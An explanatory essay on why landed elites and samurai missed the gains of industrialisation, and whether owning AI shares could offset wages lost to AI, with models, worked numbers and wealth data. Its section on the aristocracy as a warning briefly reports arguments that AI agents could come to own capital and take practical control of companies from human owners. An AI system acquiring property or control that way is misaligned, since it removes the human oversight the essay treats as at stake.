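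Inflation could destroy a payment's value before its owner had decided what to buy. After the Second World War, Japan also made landlords sell to their tenants, and paid them in bonds with a fixed money value. Inflation left these bonds worth so little that the arrangement "looked almost like confiscation", according to another article in Taiwan Review. Taiwan's crop-linked bonds protected its landlords from inflation, but their shares did not.

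For most samurai, the size of the payment probably mattered more than any of this. Jha's figures, which use a lower total for the bonds than Basco and Tang's, imply an average of ¥363 per recipient. At 7% interest, that paid about ¥25 a year. Japan's national income in 1876 averaged roughly ¥50 per family. A samurai family that spent ¥50 a year and had no other income would have used up its bonds in ten or eleven years, even if it never speculated or made a bad investment. A former lord with ¥100,000 in 5% bonds received ¥5,000 a year, and could invest his bonds in a bank and wait for the dividends.

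## Formal models of why old wealth misses new industries

Most samurai had too little left to invest after their stipends ended. British landowners were far richer, and nobody forced them to change anything, so poverty can't explain why they owned so little of the new industries. Economists have tried to explain it with formal models, in which they calculate what people would do given what they want and what they can buy. One model starts from how parents raise children, another from the demands of public office, and a third from the fact that nobody can buy shares in firms that don't exist yet.

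### Tastes that parents pass on

Doepke and Zilibotti assume that parents raise children to suit the income they expect them to have. In their model an adult lives through two periods, youth and old age, and has one child. His wellbeing is

(1 − B)(log c₁ + A(1 − n)) + B(log c₂ + A(1 − n)) − l + zV

Here c₁ and c₂ are what he spends in youth and in old age, and n is the fraction of his time that he works. B is his patience, the weight he gives to old age, and A is his taste for leisure. l is the effort he puts into shaping his child's tastes, and z is the fractional weight he gives to his child's wellbeing, V. His parents helped to form his own A and B, and he can't change them, but he can influence his child's, for example by preaching thrift or paying for riding lessons.

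If nobody can borrow or save, people spend whatever they earn in each period. An extra unit of patience then adds log(w₂/w₁) to a person's wellbeing, where w₁ and w₂ are his earnings in youth and old age. In the simulation, an artisan earns 1 while he learns his trade and 2 afterwards, so a unit of patience is worth 0.69 to him. A farm labourer earns about 1.4 in both periods, so patience is worth nothing to him. It is also worth nothing to a landowner with steady rents, who therefore has no reason to teach his son to be patient.

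The taste for leisure depends on how much a person's income depends on his own work. A wage earner does best by working a fraction 1/A of his time. A landowner does best by working

n = 1/A − m / (1 − m)

where m is the fraction of the full rent that he would still collect if he left everything to his agents. If A is 1.25 and m is 30%, the wage earner works 80% of the time and the landowner 37%. If m is 45%, the landowner doesn't work at all. A boy who will have that much free time gains more from learning to hunt or play music, so his parents teach him, and he passes some of the taste on to his own children.

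The differences in patience arise only where financial markets are poor. A person who can't borrow and considers only his own lifetime prefers the artisan's career if he gives old age a weight of more than about 0.49. If he could borrow freely, he would choose whichever career paid more over a lifetime after accounting for interest, and as an apprentice he could live partly on money borrowed against his future earnings as a master. An artisan would then have no more reason than a labourer to teach his children thrift.

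When credit is hard to get, the rich usually have an advantage because they can invest without borrowing, so differences in tastes must be large enough in the model to outweigh it. When industry arrives in the simulation, anyone can put savings into a family firm, and landowners can do so while still collecting their rents. Artisans invest at once because they are patient and hard-working, while labourers and landowners never invest.

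The artisans' descendants inherit firms, so their income depends less on their own work. Their parents begin teaching them to enjoy leisure, and within a few generations they like it as much as the landowners do. They work less, and their firms grow more slowly. Doepke and Zilibotti call this the "Buddenbrooks" effect, after Thomas Mann's novel about the decline of a merchant family. The heirs may stay more patient than the landowners, however, because investing in a business rewards waiting.

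Some evidence on leisure fits the model well. Doepke and Zilibotti cite figures for London in 1760 and 1800 in which the elite took part in leisure activities three to five times as much as other people, while the middle and lower classes hardly differed from each other.

The evidence on investment fits the model less well. If tastes also varied by chance, the model would produce a few patient landowners who invested and became very rich, which describes the Bridgewater family fairly well. But the upper classes promised about a third of the capital for new railways in the mid-1840s, which is a large share to treat as exceptions, even if only some of these investors owned estates.

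The model also only partly fits the social origins of industrialists. In Crouzet's study, the middle class made up just under 30% of the population and produced 85% of the founders, as the model predicts. But peers and gentry made up 1.4% of the population and produced 2.3% of founders, which leaves about 13% of founders for the remaining 69% of people. Per head, the landed classes were about nine times as likely as the lower classes to produce a founder. In the model they should have been no more likely, because they were equally impatient and fonder of leisure. Their wealth presumably offset some of the effect of these traits.

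A more serious weakness is that nobody in the model can sell land. Landowners can invest only what they save from their rents, so the model can explain why they saved little but not why they didn't exchange farms for shares. Impatience gives an owner no obvious reason to keep an asset that pays 3% when he could swap it for one that pays 5%, and if anything it should make him more eager for the extra income.

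### Land as a pledge of honest service

The economist Douglas Allen argues in *A theory of the pre-modern British aristocracy* (2009) that aristocrats avoided trade because of the work they did for the Crown. In his account, they sold the government trustworthiness between about 1550 and 1880, a service it could not easily get elsewhere.

The Crown could rarely tell whether an official had failed through bad luck or misconduct. A tax collector who sent in little money might have stolen some of it, or his district might have had a poor harvest. A naval captain who missed a battle might have been a coward, or he might have been blown off course. The Crown therefore gave important posts to people who would lose a great deal if it stopped trusting them. Allen calls what they stood to lose "hostage capital".

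William Shughart, reviewing Allen's later book for the Independent Institute, lists the main forms of hostage capital. An aristocrat needed an isolated and largely ornamental estate, a strict settlement to keep it whole, and an education in subjects such as Latin, dancing and good manners. He also had to give up any interest in merchant business. Panickssery's *Aristocracy and Hostage Capital* quotes Allen's figure that 72% of peers' children in the later eighteenth century went to one of four schools: Eton, Westminster, Winchester or Harrow. The friends and manners they acquired there were worth little to a man expelled from aristocratic society.

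Suppose an official could steal £10,000, with a 10% chance that somebody would find out. If that happened he would lose his office, which is worth £40,000 to him, and his hostage capital H. Stealing doesn't pay if

0.1 × (40,000 + H) > 10,000

so H must be more than £60,000. A family that has sunk £80,000 in a country seat and aristocratic connections can be trusted. If it had put £40,000 of that into a merchant house instead, it could not be, because a disgraced official could still live on the profits of trade. On this theory, diversifying made a family less fit for office, and the business profits it gave up were part of the price of the post.

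Readers of Panickssery's summary objected that punishment is useless if nobody can detect dishonesty, and that if somebody can, courts could punish it without country houses. On the first point, even a small chance of detection is enough to deter dishonesty when the loss is large. Langlois (2013), in a review essay on Allen's book, suggests an answer to the second. A patron judged a man's loyalty over many years rather than by any single act, so he could presumably drop someone on suspicion, without the proof a court would need.

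The theory explains spending on parks and Latin lessons better than it explains ownership of rented farms, because most of a great estate was a poor hostage. A disgraced duke might lose his offices and invitations, but his tenants still paid their rent. Strict settlement further weakened the Crown's leverage by protecting the family's income along with its land.

Allen (2011), summarising his book *The Institutional Revolution*, says the arrangement ended because measurement improved. With accurate clocks, standard weights and better roads, the government could appoint officials on merit, check their work and pay them for doing it well. According to Allen's *Purchase, Patronage, and Professions*, almost all offices switched to salaried staff in the first half of the nineteenth century. Business profits were also rising, so the pledge to forgo them cost families more at a time when it was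 becoming less useful.

Langlois thinks the growth of government and trade mattered more than measurement. The British civil service grew from about 2,500 members in 1688 to 167,628 in 1914, too many for patrons to know most of them personally. Imperial China had chosen officials by examination long before, with measuring technology no better than Europe's. This is a strong objection to measurement as the only cause. Langlois interprets the aristocracy's costly habits partly as a way of holding together an elite whose members shared privileges instead of fighting over them. If he is right, landowners had a reason to keep up these habits for as long as the privileges lasted, even after clerks had taken over customs administration.

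On Allen's account, landed families should have started moving into business by about 1850, as salaried posts replaced patronage. Families with no hope of office should have moved earlier. Koyama (2012) admires Allen's book but complains that it does not always seriously consider rival explanations. One simple alternative, which a reader suggested to Panickssery, is that landed families enjoyed their beautiful country houses and their parties.

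### Firms that investors cannot buy yet

The investors in the third model have ordinary tastes and no public duties. *Displacement risk and asset returns* (Gârleanu, Kogan and Panageas, 2012) describes an economy in which each new generation brings new firms and skills. Innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and the value of older workers' skills. Existing investors would like to own part of the new firms to offset these losses, but they can't buy shares from founders who are still at school or not yet born.

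Suppose that existing households own every firm and do all the work, and that output is £100. If no new technology arrives, output next period is again £100 and they receive all of it. If one does arrive, output rises to £150, but new founders and workers receive half. The existing households get £75, so their income has fallen by a quarter in an economy that has grown by half. (Chen (2026), in *Hedging the Singularity*, uses the same proportions for a sudden advance in AI.) More generally, if output grows by a fraction g and newcomers take a fraction s of the new total, existing households receive

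(1 + g)(1 − s)

times what they had before. With g at 50%, they lose whenever newcomers take more than a third.

Existing households and future founders could both gain from a deal made in advance. The households would promise the founders some income if the technology never arrived, in return for some of their shares if it did. But the founders aren't yet around to sign it. Economists call this market incomplete because the asset that would insure households against the risk isn't for sale. *Left Behind* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and Stoffman, 2018) points out that even adult inventors can't sell claims on ideas they haven't had yet. The paper adds that shareholders miss part of the gains even when they own the innovating company, because some of the money goes to the innovators.

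Investors can still buy shares in existing companies that would do well out of the new technology. To see what they would pay, suppose there is a 20% chance that it arrives. On one common assumption about how much people dislike risk, a household values an extra pound (100/75)² = 1.78 times as much when it has £75 as when it has £100. Suppose also that households are impatient, and value a pound next period at 70p today if nothing changes. They then value a pound at 1.78 × 70p, or about £1.24, if the technology arrives. The price of any asset is

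0.8 × 0.70 × (payment without the technology) + 0.2 × 1.24 × (payment with it)

| | Pays without the technology | Pays with it | Price today | Average return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share that gains from the technology | £0.90 | £1.40 | £0.85 | 17% |
| Safe bond | £1.00 | £1.00 | £0.81 | 24% |
| Share that loses from it | £1.10 | £0.60 | £0.77 | 31% |

(The returns are for the whole period, which could be a decade or more.)

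All three assets pay £1 on average. Investors pay the most for the share that gains from the technology because it pays best when they are poor, so its average return is the lowest. People buy fire insurance for the same reason, even though the average customer gets back less than he pays in.

Gârleanu and colleagues use this risk to help explain why shares that are cheap relative to a company's assets have tended to earn more than expensive "growth" shares, and why shares in general have earned so much more than safe bonds. An earlier version of the paper, *The Demographics of Innovation and Asset Returns* (Panageas, Kogan and Gârleanu, 2009), argues that new entrants threaten the profits of all existing firms together, so investors want extra return for holding any of them.

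Modern data provide evidence of displacement. Gârleanu and colleagues found support for their model in differences in consumption between households of different generations. *Technological Innovation and Labor Income Risk* (Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2020) found in American administrative records that when a firm's competitors innovated, its workers tended to earn less afterward and faced a higher risk of a large loss in earnings.

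The weakest assumption is that outsiders can buy nothing from founders until it is too late, since founders do sell some of their shares early through intermediaries such as venture capital funds. *Finance in a Time of Disruptive Growth* (Gârleanu and Panageas, 2022) allows for these sales by treating the finance industry as a costly way of sharing these risks. In that model, how much outsiders miss depends on what the intermediaries charge and how many founders they reach.

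The model also doesn't fit British landowners well. Industrial growth probably raised their rents by increasing the population and its demand for food, so until the 1870s their income was rising even as their share of national wealth fell. They therefore needed a hedge much less than the households in the example. Innovation hurt them later, when railways and steamships brought cheap foreign grain. At that point they should have wanted shares that gained from the new transport, such as the American railways the Earl of Leicester bought. The Strodes mostly bought government bonds, which would not have risen to offset falling rents.

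### Evidence that could separate the explanations

These explanations could all be partly true, since one landowner may have hated business while another wanted a post at court. But they lead to different predictions.

| | Inherited tastes | Pledge for office | Founders' shares not for sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities that anyone can buy | landowners buy few | families seeking office buy few | landowners buy them, above all as a hedge |
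| When landowners move into business | no sudden change | by about 1850, as salaried posts spread | when firms start selling shares |
| Who misses the gains | landowners and labourers | families seeking office | almost everyone except founders |
| Heirs of industrialists | work less and enjoy more leisure | leave trade if they want office | miss the next new industry |

Eighteenth-century landowners bought few of the securities that were openly on sale. Doepke and Zilibotti cite research showing that the urban middle classes bought most government bonds. The East India Company's shareholders between 1756 and 1791 were mainly people such as merchants, clergymen, officers and shopkeepers, and the landed class did not invest on a large scale. Founders' reluctance to sell shares can't explain this, because anyone with money could have bought these securities. Low saving can explain it, and so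 can the pledge, because bonds that a man could keep after a disgrace could not serve as one.

The tastes explanation fits the nineteenth century less well. Landowners were still living on steady rents, so the model doesn't predict that they would become more patient, yet gentlemen put large sums into railways and Leicester bought securities on several continents. This shift into securities makes more sense if landowners had been waiting for more securities that suited them, though it doesn't show that they would have bought factories. Bond and Morton also found that peers' wealth began to decline only after the First World War, which is hard to reconcile with generations of living beyond their means.

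The timing of Cambridge graduates' move into business seems to support Allen. They began going into banking and business only after 1850, as the proportion entering the Church fell from 62% to 38%. But medicine and law also drew more graduates, and businessmen's sons may have made up a larger share of students by then. Aristocrats joined company boards in growing numbers only from the 1880s, and David Cannadine found that nearly all the landowners who did so were short of money. If the end of patronage had freed aristocrats to go into business, rich peers should have joined boards as well.

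Doepke and Zilibotti also argue against explanations that rest on privilege alone. They point out that aristocratic attitudes to work and leisure spread through the middle classes during the nineteenth century, when those attitudes were becoming less useful for gaining power. This counts against Allen's theory as a full explanation of the attitudes, but he could still be right about how they began. Catholic landowners would be a better test of his theory, because the law kept them out of most public offices until 1829, which gave them much less reason than their Protestant neighbours to avoid trade before then.

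The heirs of industrialists fell behind, as the tastes model predicts. Doepke and Zilibotti cite a study by Nicholas of 1,149 British business leaders born between 1789 and 1937. Those who inherited firms accumulated wealth slowly, and the third generation clearly did worse than founders or hired managers. But an heir who worked hard while new competitors took his customers would also have accumulated little. To tell whether tastes or competition held heirs back, we would need to know how they spent their time and money, and how fast rival firms were growing.

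Founders came from such varied backgrounds that a willing investor would have struggled to identify them in advance. In Crouzet's sample, 22% of industrialists were the sons of yeomen and farmers, and no more than 40% had fathers in the same industry or a closely connected one. A landowner in 1770 who wanted a share in the cotton fortunes of 1800 would have had to identify future founders, many of them farmers' sons, while they were still children. This is good support for the displacement model, but a rich London merchant would have faced the same difficulty, so it can't explain why landowners in particular missed out.

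Share prices are the hardest evidence to interpret. If investors were buying protection against displacement, shares in new industries should have been expensive and returned less than others. The poor returns of oil companies on the British market before 1929 fit this explanation, but the good returns of coal, iron and steel companies fit it less well. A low return could also mean that buyers had been too optimistic, as many were about railways in 1845. Prices and dividends would look the same whether investors overpaid by mistake or knowingly paid for protection.

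## Whether owning shares would offset wages lost to AI

A worker who expects AI to take her job could buy shares in companies that would profit from it, so that her dividends would rise as her wages fell. Whether this would work depends on how much the shares would gain and how many she could afford. It also depends on whether the companies whose shares she can buy today will own much of an economy that AI has transformed.

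### The aristocracy as a warning

The AI researcher Beren Millidge (2024) doubts that owning shares would make up for lost wages. In *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*, he considers a future in which AI does most of the work and humans live on income from their capital. He points out that the landed aristocracy entered the Industrial Revolution in a similar position, with most of the capital and control of the government, and lost its dominance within 100 to 200 years. He gives five reasons why today's owners could lose their position too.

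- The most valuable kind of capital changes. Factories earned more than farmland and could expand faster, so industrialists overtook landowners from a much smaller start. Computing power or AI systems could overtake today's assets in the same way.
- Nobody can buy a slice of the whole economy. Index funds hold large, established companies, while most of the growth in a technological revolution comes from new firms, many of which need little outside money.
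- Some of the gains leak to other people. To keep them all, owners would have to charge each user of their capital the most that user could pay. They can't work this out when the technology is new, just as a landlord who knew farming could not tell what a factory site was worth.
- Leaks compound. Newcomers invest what they gain and become owners themselves, so the original owners' share keeps shrinking, and it shrinks faster when the economy grows faster.
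- Shareholders have little control over the companies they own, because managers know more about the business and have more reason to attend to it. AI managers could widen this gap.

The historical evidence best supports his point about index funds. Early mill owners sold few shares to outsiders, and companies already listed in 1968 contributed little to the American market's rise in the computer age.

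But landowners did buy into industries that needed outside capital, such as canals and railways. Millidge says that industrial ventures needed huge investment, but also that they grew from one small loan. Each description fits some industries, and landowners had much better access to those that needed huge investment.

He also thinks that landlords before industrialization took nearly everything their tenants could pay. English landlords often took less, because customary leases kept rents below the market level. Tenants therefore kept some of the gains while landowners still dominated the country, which suggests that an elite can stay dominant for a long time without capturing all the gains.

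His five reasons do not include taxes. British peers' personal wealth kept pace with output per head until after the First World War and fell once governments taxed large inheritances heavily. Prussia fits his account better because industrialists outnumbered landowners among the richest people there before any comparable rise in taxes.

In Britain and Prussia the newcomers were other people, but Millidge worries most about AI agents that own property and invest it for themselves. He sees little commercial reason to build such agents when obedient ones would be just as useful, but thinks they could arise through mistakes, malice or a gradual loosening of human control. A household trying to replace lost wages would be no better off if the gains went to human founders rather than AI agents.

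### The case that capital will matter more

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), Trammell and Patel expect AI to make owning capital far more important. They argue that capital and labour have depended on each other until now. A third hammer is little use to a worker with two hands, so when the rich accumulated more capital, each piece earned less and wages rose. If robots can do all the work, including building more robots, this limit disappears.

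Economists measure how easily firms can replace workers with machines by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model,

capital income / labour income = (a / (1 − a)) × (K / L)^((σ − 1) / σ)

where K / L is capital per worker and a is capital's share of income at the start, when K / L equals 1. Suppose a is 30% and capital per worker doubles. If σ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 18%. If σ is 2, it rises to 38%. Most estimates put σ below 1 so far, and Trammell and Patel expect AI to push it well above 1.

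Wages can rise even as labour's share of income falls. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is 2, a hundredfold increase in capital per worker raises capital's share to 81%, but output grows almost 14-fold and wages 3.7-fold. Wages could still fall if the technology changed so that firms needed fewer workers, and a particular worker could lose her job while average pay was rising. She needs a hedge in either case, but she can't work out how large it should be from the rise in capital's share alone.

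The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share may rise to 60% or 70%, but thinks it would approach 100% only under one of two extreme conditions: people become useless at every task, or investment stays profitable however much capital accumulates. He adds that fast progress quickly makes machines obsolete. Trammell and Patel cite an estimate that AI processors lose 30% of their value a year. At that rate, the owner of $100,000 of processors must earn $35,000 a year to make a 5% profit. Much of capital's larger share would therefore be spent on replacing old equipment.

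If capital becomes more important, people who own some now should benefit. The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays on AI and political power, calls the common belief that money will matter less after artificial general intelligence "exactly backwards". Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an earlier essay with a similar argument, which predicts that inequality will freeze and each family will keep its place, because everyone will have about equally good AI advisers and earn the same return, and nobody will be able to get rich by working.

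That forecast conflicts with Millidge's, because equal returns for everyone would protect existing owners from dilution. Trammell and Patel instead expect rich investors to earn higher returns than small ones, partly because many of the fastest-growing firms will be private. They also think an ordinary house is a poor asset to own in an automated economy. The median American house costs as much as 400 acres of Montana pasture but contributes nothing to making computers or robots.

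Trammell and Patel therefore agree with Millidge that an ordinary saver could miss the best investments, but they disagree with him about who would get the gains. New entrepreneurs have often overtaken old families, but Trammell and Patel expect this to stop once the entrepreneurs are AI systems that somebody owns. In a reply to their essay, the AI researcher Jan Kulveit cites Millidge and argues that AIs will probably end up owning the capital, because they will know more about the new economy than human investors do. The law doesn't let AI systems own property, which favours Trammell and Patel's view for now. But a human owner who can't understand what his AI managers are doing might keep only a formal title to the profits.

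### Growing richer with a smaller share

Millidge concedes that people with capital could grow much richer even as their share of the economy shrinks towards zero. Suppose the original owners start with all the wealth, spend nothing, and the economy's wealth doubles ten times. In each doubling, existing owners together receive a fraction k of the growth, split in proportion to their holdings, and newcomers get the rest. Each doubling multiplies the original owners' share by (1 + k) / 2.

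| Growth going to existing owners (k) | Original owners' share after ten doublings | Their wealth, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 974 times |
| 90% | 60% | 613 times |
| 50% | 6% | 58 times |
| 10% | 0.3% | 2.6 times |

Millidge is right that owners must capture all the growth to keep their whole share. But if they capture 50% of it, which he thinks is probably more than incumbents do, they still end up 58 times richer. That would be ample for food or medicine. It might buy less of anything scarce, such as a house on the best beach, because the whole economy would be about 1,000 times richer and other people could bid more.

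A person with an index fund already has almost no say in how companies behave, and Millidge thinks human owners in general could lose practical control of companies well before AIs own more than they do. He expects humans to keep political power longer than economic power, and thinks governments would probably share some of the gains from AI with people who no longer work.

All of this assumes that property rights survive. *How much of their original capital did the French nobility retain*, a question on the forum LessWrong, compares today's savers with nobles who lost their property by force in the French Revolution. It adds that a few powerful owners could dispossess the others through complex laws and loopholes. Buying shares in more companies would give little protection against either kind of loss.

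### What investors would pay for protection

In *Hedging the Singularity*, Chen asks how much investors would pay for AI stocks if they feared a sudden leap in AI. The July 2026 version builds on displacement risk, the risk that new technology moves income to people whose firms outsiders can't yet buy.

The economy in the model has two kinds of public stock. AI companies start with 15% of all dividends and other companies have 85%. Each year there is a small chance of a leap that raises total consumption by 50% but halves the typical household's share of it, so the household consumes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 times as much as before, a fall of 25%. The leap also raises AI companies' part of all dividends from 15% to 32%. Dividends on each kind of stock therefore grow by a factor of

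AI stocks: (0.32 / 0.15) × 1.5 = 3.2

other stocks: (0.68 / 0.85) × 1.5 = 1.2

This makes AI stocks the better hedge, so investors will accept a lower return on them. The table shows the price of each kind of stock as a multiple of its yearly dividends.

| Yearly chance of a leap | AI stocks | Other stocks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.4 | 9.8 |
| 0.5% | 15.5 | 11.1 |
| 1% | 26.5 | 13.3 |
| 1%, with a fifth of leaps causing extinction | 20.5 | 12.0 |

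The risk of extinction makes both kinds of stock cheaper, because nobody would be alive to collect the dividends.

If a leap in AI has a 1% chance of happening each year, AI stocks cost twice as much as other stocks for each dollar of dividends. In years without a leap, those prices imply a yearly return of about 5.8% on AI stocks and 9.7% on the rest. There is an 82% chance that 20 years would pass without a leap. In that case, $100,000 would grow to about $312,000 in AI stocks and $636,000 in other stocks, with dividends reinvested, so a household that bought AI stocks as protection would have given up about $324,000 for protection it didn't use.

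AI agents wrote nearly all of the paper. Chen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Board, gave them a page-and-a-half outline and 25 automated tests. He picked the best of five drafts, had the agents revise it repeatedly, and corrected a handful of errors by hand. The published prices follow from the model's equations, but they are not forecasts because the size of the leap and the household's loss are assumptions.

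In the preface, which he wrote himself, Chen also corrects the paper's third proposition, that households that can't insure themselves might block AI even when a good outcome is more likely than a bad one. In one example, a very cautious household would give up 1% of its consumption forever to stop a technology with a 70% chance of increasing its share. Chen says the proposition is wrong as written and holds only without the risk of extinction. The paper assigns extinction a value of zero and every standard of living a negative value, so the household in its model would prefer extinction to any standard of living.

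The model can't show that fear of displacement explains today's high prices for AI stocks. Chen's paper notes that the technology-heavy NASDAQ index has risen about 50% more than the broader S&P 500 since 2015. But investors who simply expected AI companies to earn more would also have bid up their shares, and some of the rise reflects past profit growth.

### A household that loses $30,000 a year

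Suppose a household owns $100,000 of AI stocks that pay 4% a year, and a leap in AI then costs it $30,000 a year in wages. With Chen's numbers, its dividends rise from $4,000 to $12,800. The extra $8,800 replaces 29% of the lost wages. To replace all of them, the household would need

$30,000 / (0.04 × 2.2) = about $341,000

of AI stocks, where 2.2 is the increase in dividends as a multiple of their starting level.

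The whole market would be a much weaker hedge because its dividends would rise by only 50%. At the same 4% yield, the household would need $1.5 million in shares. If it owned only companies outside AI, whose dividends would rise by 20%, it would need $3.75 million.

These sums depend heavily on what the household pays for its stocks. The next table keeps the 3.2-fold rise in AI dividends and changes only the price.

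| Price, as a multiple of dividends | First-year dividends on $100,000 | Rise after the leap | AI stocks needed to replace $30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.4 | $9,600 | $21,200 | $142,000 |
| 15.5 | $6,500 | $14,200 | $211,000 |
| 25 | $4,000 | $8,800 | $341,000 |
| 26.5 | $3,800 | $8,300 | $361,000 |
| 100 | $1,000 | $2,200 | $1,364,000 |

If many people worried about their jobs buy AI stocks, they push up the price of protection. Someone who buys after prices rise from 10.4 to 26.5 times dividends needs about two and a half times as much money for the same hedge. Every price in Chen's table is below 100 times dividends (a 1% dividend yield), but some technology companies yield less than 1%, and others pay no dividend.

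High prices also reduce the advantage of AI stocks over others. At the prices in Chen's 1% case, $100,000 of other stocks pays about $7,500 a year before the leap and $9,000 after it, while $100,000 of AI stocks pays $3,800 and then $12,100. An investor who chooses AI stocks therefore gets $3,700 a year less before the leap and about $3,000 a year more after it.

If share prices rose as much as dividends, her original $100,000 of shares, yielding 4%, would be worth $320,000. By gradually selling them and spending the dividends, she could replace her lost wages for about 12 years, as well as the $4,000 a year in dividends she already spent. This might be enough for someone aged 55 but not for someone aged 30.

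But share prices may not keep up with dividends. In Chen's 1% case, the price of AI stocks falls from 26.5 to about 19.5 times dividends after the first leap, because a second leap would raise their dividends by a smaller multiple. A $100,000 stake would then be worth about $235,000. Trammell and Patel warn that prices could even fall while dividends rise. This could happen if AI made new investments so profitable that interest rates rose sharply.

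A simple way to value a stock is to divide its next yearly dividend by the gap between the return buyers require and the dividend growth they expect. With a dividend of $4,000, a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, the price is $100,000. If the dividend rose to $12,800 but buyers required 18%, with expected growth unchanged, the price would be $80,000. A household that lived on its dividends would be better off, but one that had planned to sell its shares would get less for them.

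A family can buy more AI stocks from other households, but those households then have less protection against lost wages. The 25% fall in consumption in Chen's model already accounts for the typical household's earnings from public stocks, so households as a group could reduce the fall only by acquiring more stock from the AI owners.

### When jobs and shares fail together

Economists call the value of a person's future earnings her human capital. *Artificial Intelligence, Human Capital Risk and Household Portfolio Choice*, a 2026 Cambridge working paper, treats AI as a risk to human capital, one that affects how households should invest. The right portfolio depends on whether wages and shares tend to fall together.

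Wages and stock returns are almost unrelated for the average American household, according to the Yale economist James Choi. He told Investment Officer, a financial news site, that future wages therefore behave like a large bond, so most households can take more risk with their savings. His evidence comes from years in which AI had not yet displaced many workers. If AI lowered wages while raising profits, the case for shares would be stronger than he suggests. But if it made a worker's future wages much less certain, she could no longer treat them as a bond.

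Lower earners have reason to be more careful. *Life Cycle Portfolio Choice with Human Capital and Social Security* (Scott, Shoven and colleagues, 2026) starts from evidence that lower earners' wages move more closely with the stock market. Shares that protected a low-paid worker against a leap in AI could therefore make an ordinary recession harder on her, because her wages and shares may fall together. In the paper's model, the best retirement portfolios for lower earners differ substantially from a target-date fund, which moves savers from shares into bonds as they approach retirement.

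AI shares could also fall if the technology disappointed investors. If a household bought $341,000 of AI stocks and they halved in value, it would lose about $170,000, nearly six years of the wages it was trying to protect. If the crash also caused a recession, the household might lose those wages as well.

People who work for AI companies are especially exposed. Fortune (2026) points out that a young employee's salary, bonus, career and company shares may all depend on the same market. Some employees have paper gains of 20 times or more. Selling part of their shares would reduce the risk of losing their job and savings together. A translator might buy the same shares as a hedge, because she could lose work as the company succeeded.

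She might also hedge by owning shares in companies outside the AI industry. Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang (2025) measured how much generative AI could disrupt the work done at each listed American company. In the two weeks after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, the companies with the most exposed workforces gained almost 5% in value relative to those with the least exposed. Investors apparently expected employers to benefit from technology that could do some of their workers' tasks.

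A 5% gain on a $100,000 holding is $5,000, which would replace two months of the $30,000 in lost annual wages. The gain shows that such shares can rise on news that threatens workers, as a hedge must. But the prices reflected what investors believed in the first two weeks, so the eventual effect could be much larger, or it could vanish if competition forced companies to pass their savings on to customers.

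Most workers would need a long time to build a shareholding large enough to offset lost wages. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) cites average pay of $33 an hour in the jobs most exposed to AI and $20 in the least exposed. At 2,000 hours a year, $33 an hour comes to $66,000. A worker who saved a tenth of that each year and earned a 5% annual return would need about 26 years to reach $341,000. The paper also models low-wealth households that lose wages to automation. They have almost no savings and can borrow little, so they soon cut spending when their income falls.

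### Transfers in place of shares

For people who can't save enough, Chen considers a tax on AI owners that would fund payments to households after a leap, even those that had bought no shares. In his most extreme example, output grows tenfold and the typical household would otherwise lose half its consumption. A 30% tax would raise that household's consumption to 3.5 times its earlier level, even if the government wasted 27% of the money.

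Chen's paper presents transfers as most useful after explosive growth, but they also help in the milder case. With the same 30% tax rate and the same waste, the household ends up about 5% better off than before the leap instead of 25% worse off. The calculation assumes the owners stay and pay the tax.

Trammell and Patel think investors could easily move their capital out of a country that raised its tax on it. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and he puts all his new investment in the other. If capital earns 5% a year, he needs a little over eight years to have twice as much in the low-tax country as in the high-tax one. If it earns 100%, he needs less than a year. An economic leap large enough for the tax to fund generous payments could therefore also make the tax easier to avoid, unless governments agreed on a common rate.

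## What households own and can buy in 2026

A household that hopes to replace wages with AI dividends needs a large shareholding, and few American households have one. In the third quarter of 2025 the richest 1% owned $28.3 trillion of shares and mutual funds, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%* (2026). The Federal Reserve puts the holdings of the next 9% at $20.9 trillion. The poorest half owned 1.1% of the total, and the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares* (2026) shows the same share in early 2026.

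### Who could replace lost wages

Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that stocks made up a record 33% of household wealth at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. Figures in Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) imply total household wealth of about $173 trillion, so households held about $57 trillion in stocks.

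The table spreads these shares over about 134 million households. In its scenario, a leap in AI costs each household $30,000 a year in wages, household shares yield 4%, and dividends rise as in Chen's model, by 50% across the market and 220% at AI companies.

| Households | Shares and funds | Average holding | Lost wages replaced by the whole market | Lost wages replaced by AI stocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
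| Richest 1% | $28.3 trillion | $21 million | all | all |
| Next 9% | $20.9 trillion | $1.7 million | all | all |
| Next 40% | $7 trillion | $130,000 | 9% | 38% |
| Poorest half | $0.6 trillion | $9,000 | under 1% | 3% |

Half of American households could therefore replace almost nothing, whatever shares they chose. Most of the next 40% would do worse than their group's average in the table, because a few large holdings raise it.

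These figures leave out workplace pensions, which are spread more evenly. Households in the richest 1% but outside the richest 0.1% own about 26% of shares. They hold 10.6% of the money in defined contribution plans such as the 401(k), which build up investments in each worker's name (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Contribution Pension Entitlements*, 2026). They hold only 5.0% of defined benefit pensions, which promise an income based on pay and years of service (Federal Reserve, *Share of Defined Benefit Pension Entitlements*, 2026).

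But defined benefit pensions, the most evenly spread kind, are the weakest hedge because they pay the same promised income however much AI companies earn, like the bonds the Strodes bought. A 401(k) can hold shares and gain from AI, but a worker who takes the money out before age 59½ usually owes an extra 10% in tax.

### Earnings and homes

For most working households, the largest asset is their future earnings. Someone who expects to earn $66,000 a year for another 25 years has future earnings worth about $930,000 today, discounted at 5% a year. That is seven times the average shareholding of the middle group in the table.

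A worker can't exchange her next 25 years of pay for shares before AI reduces that pay. An English life tenant, by contrast, could sell land with his adult son's agreement, and after 1882 he could sell most of it alone. The worker can only save part of each month's wages, and she can't add to those savings from her pay once the wages stop.

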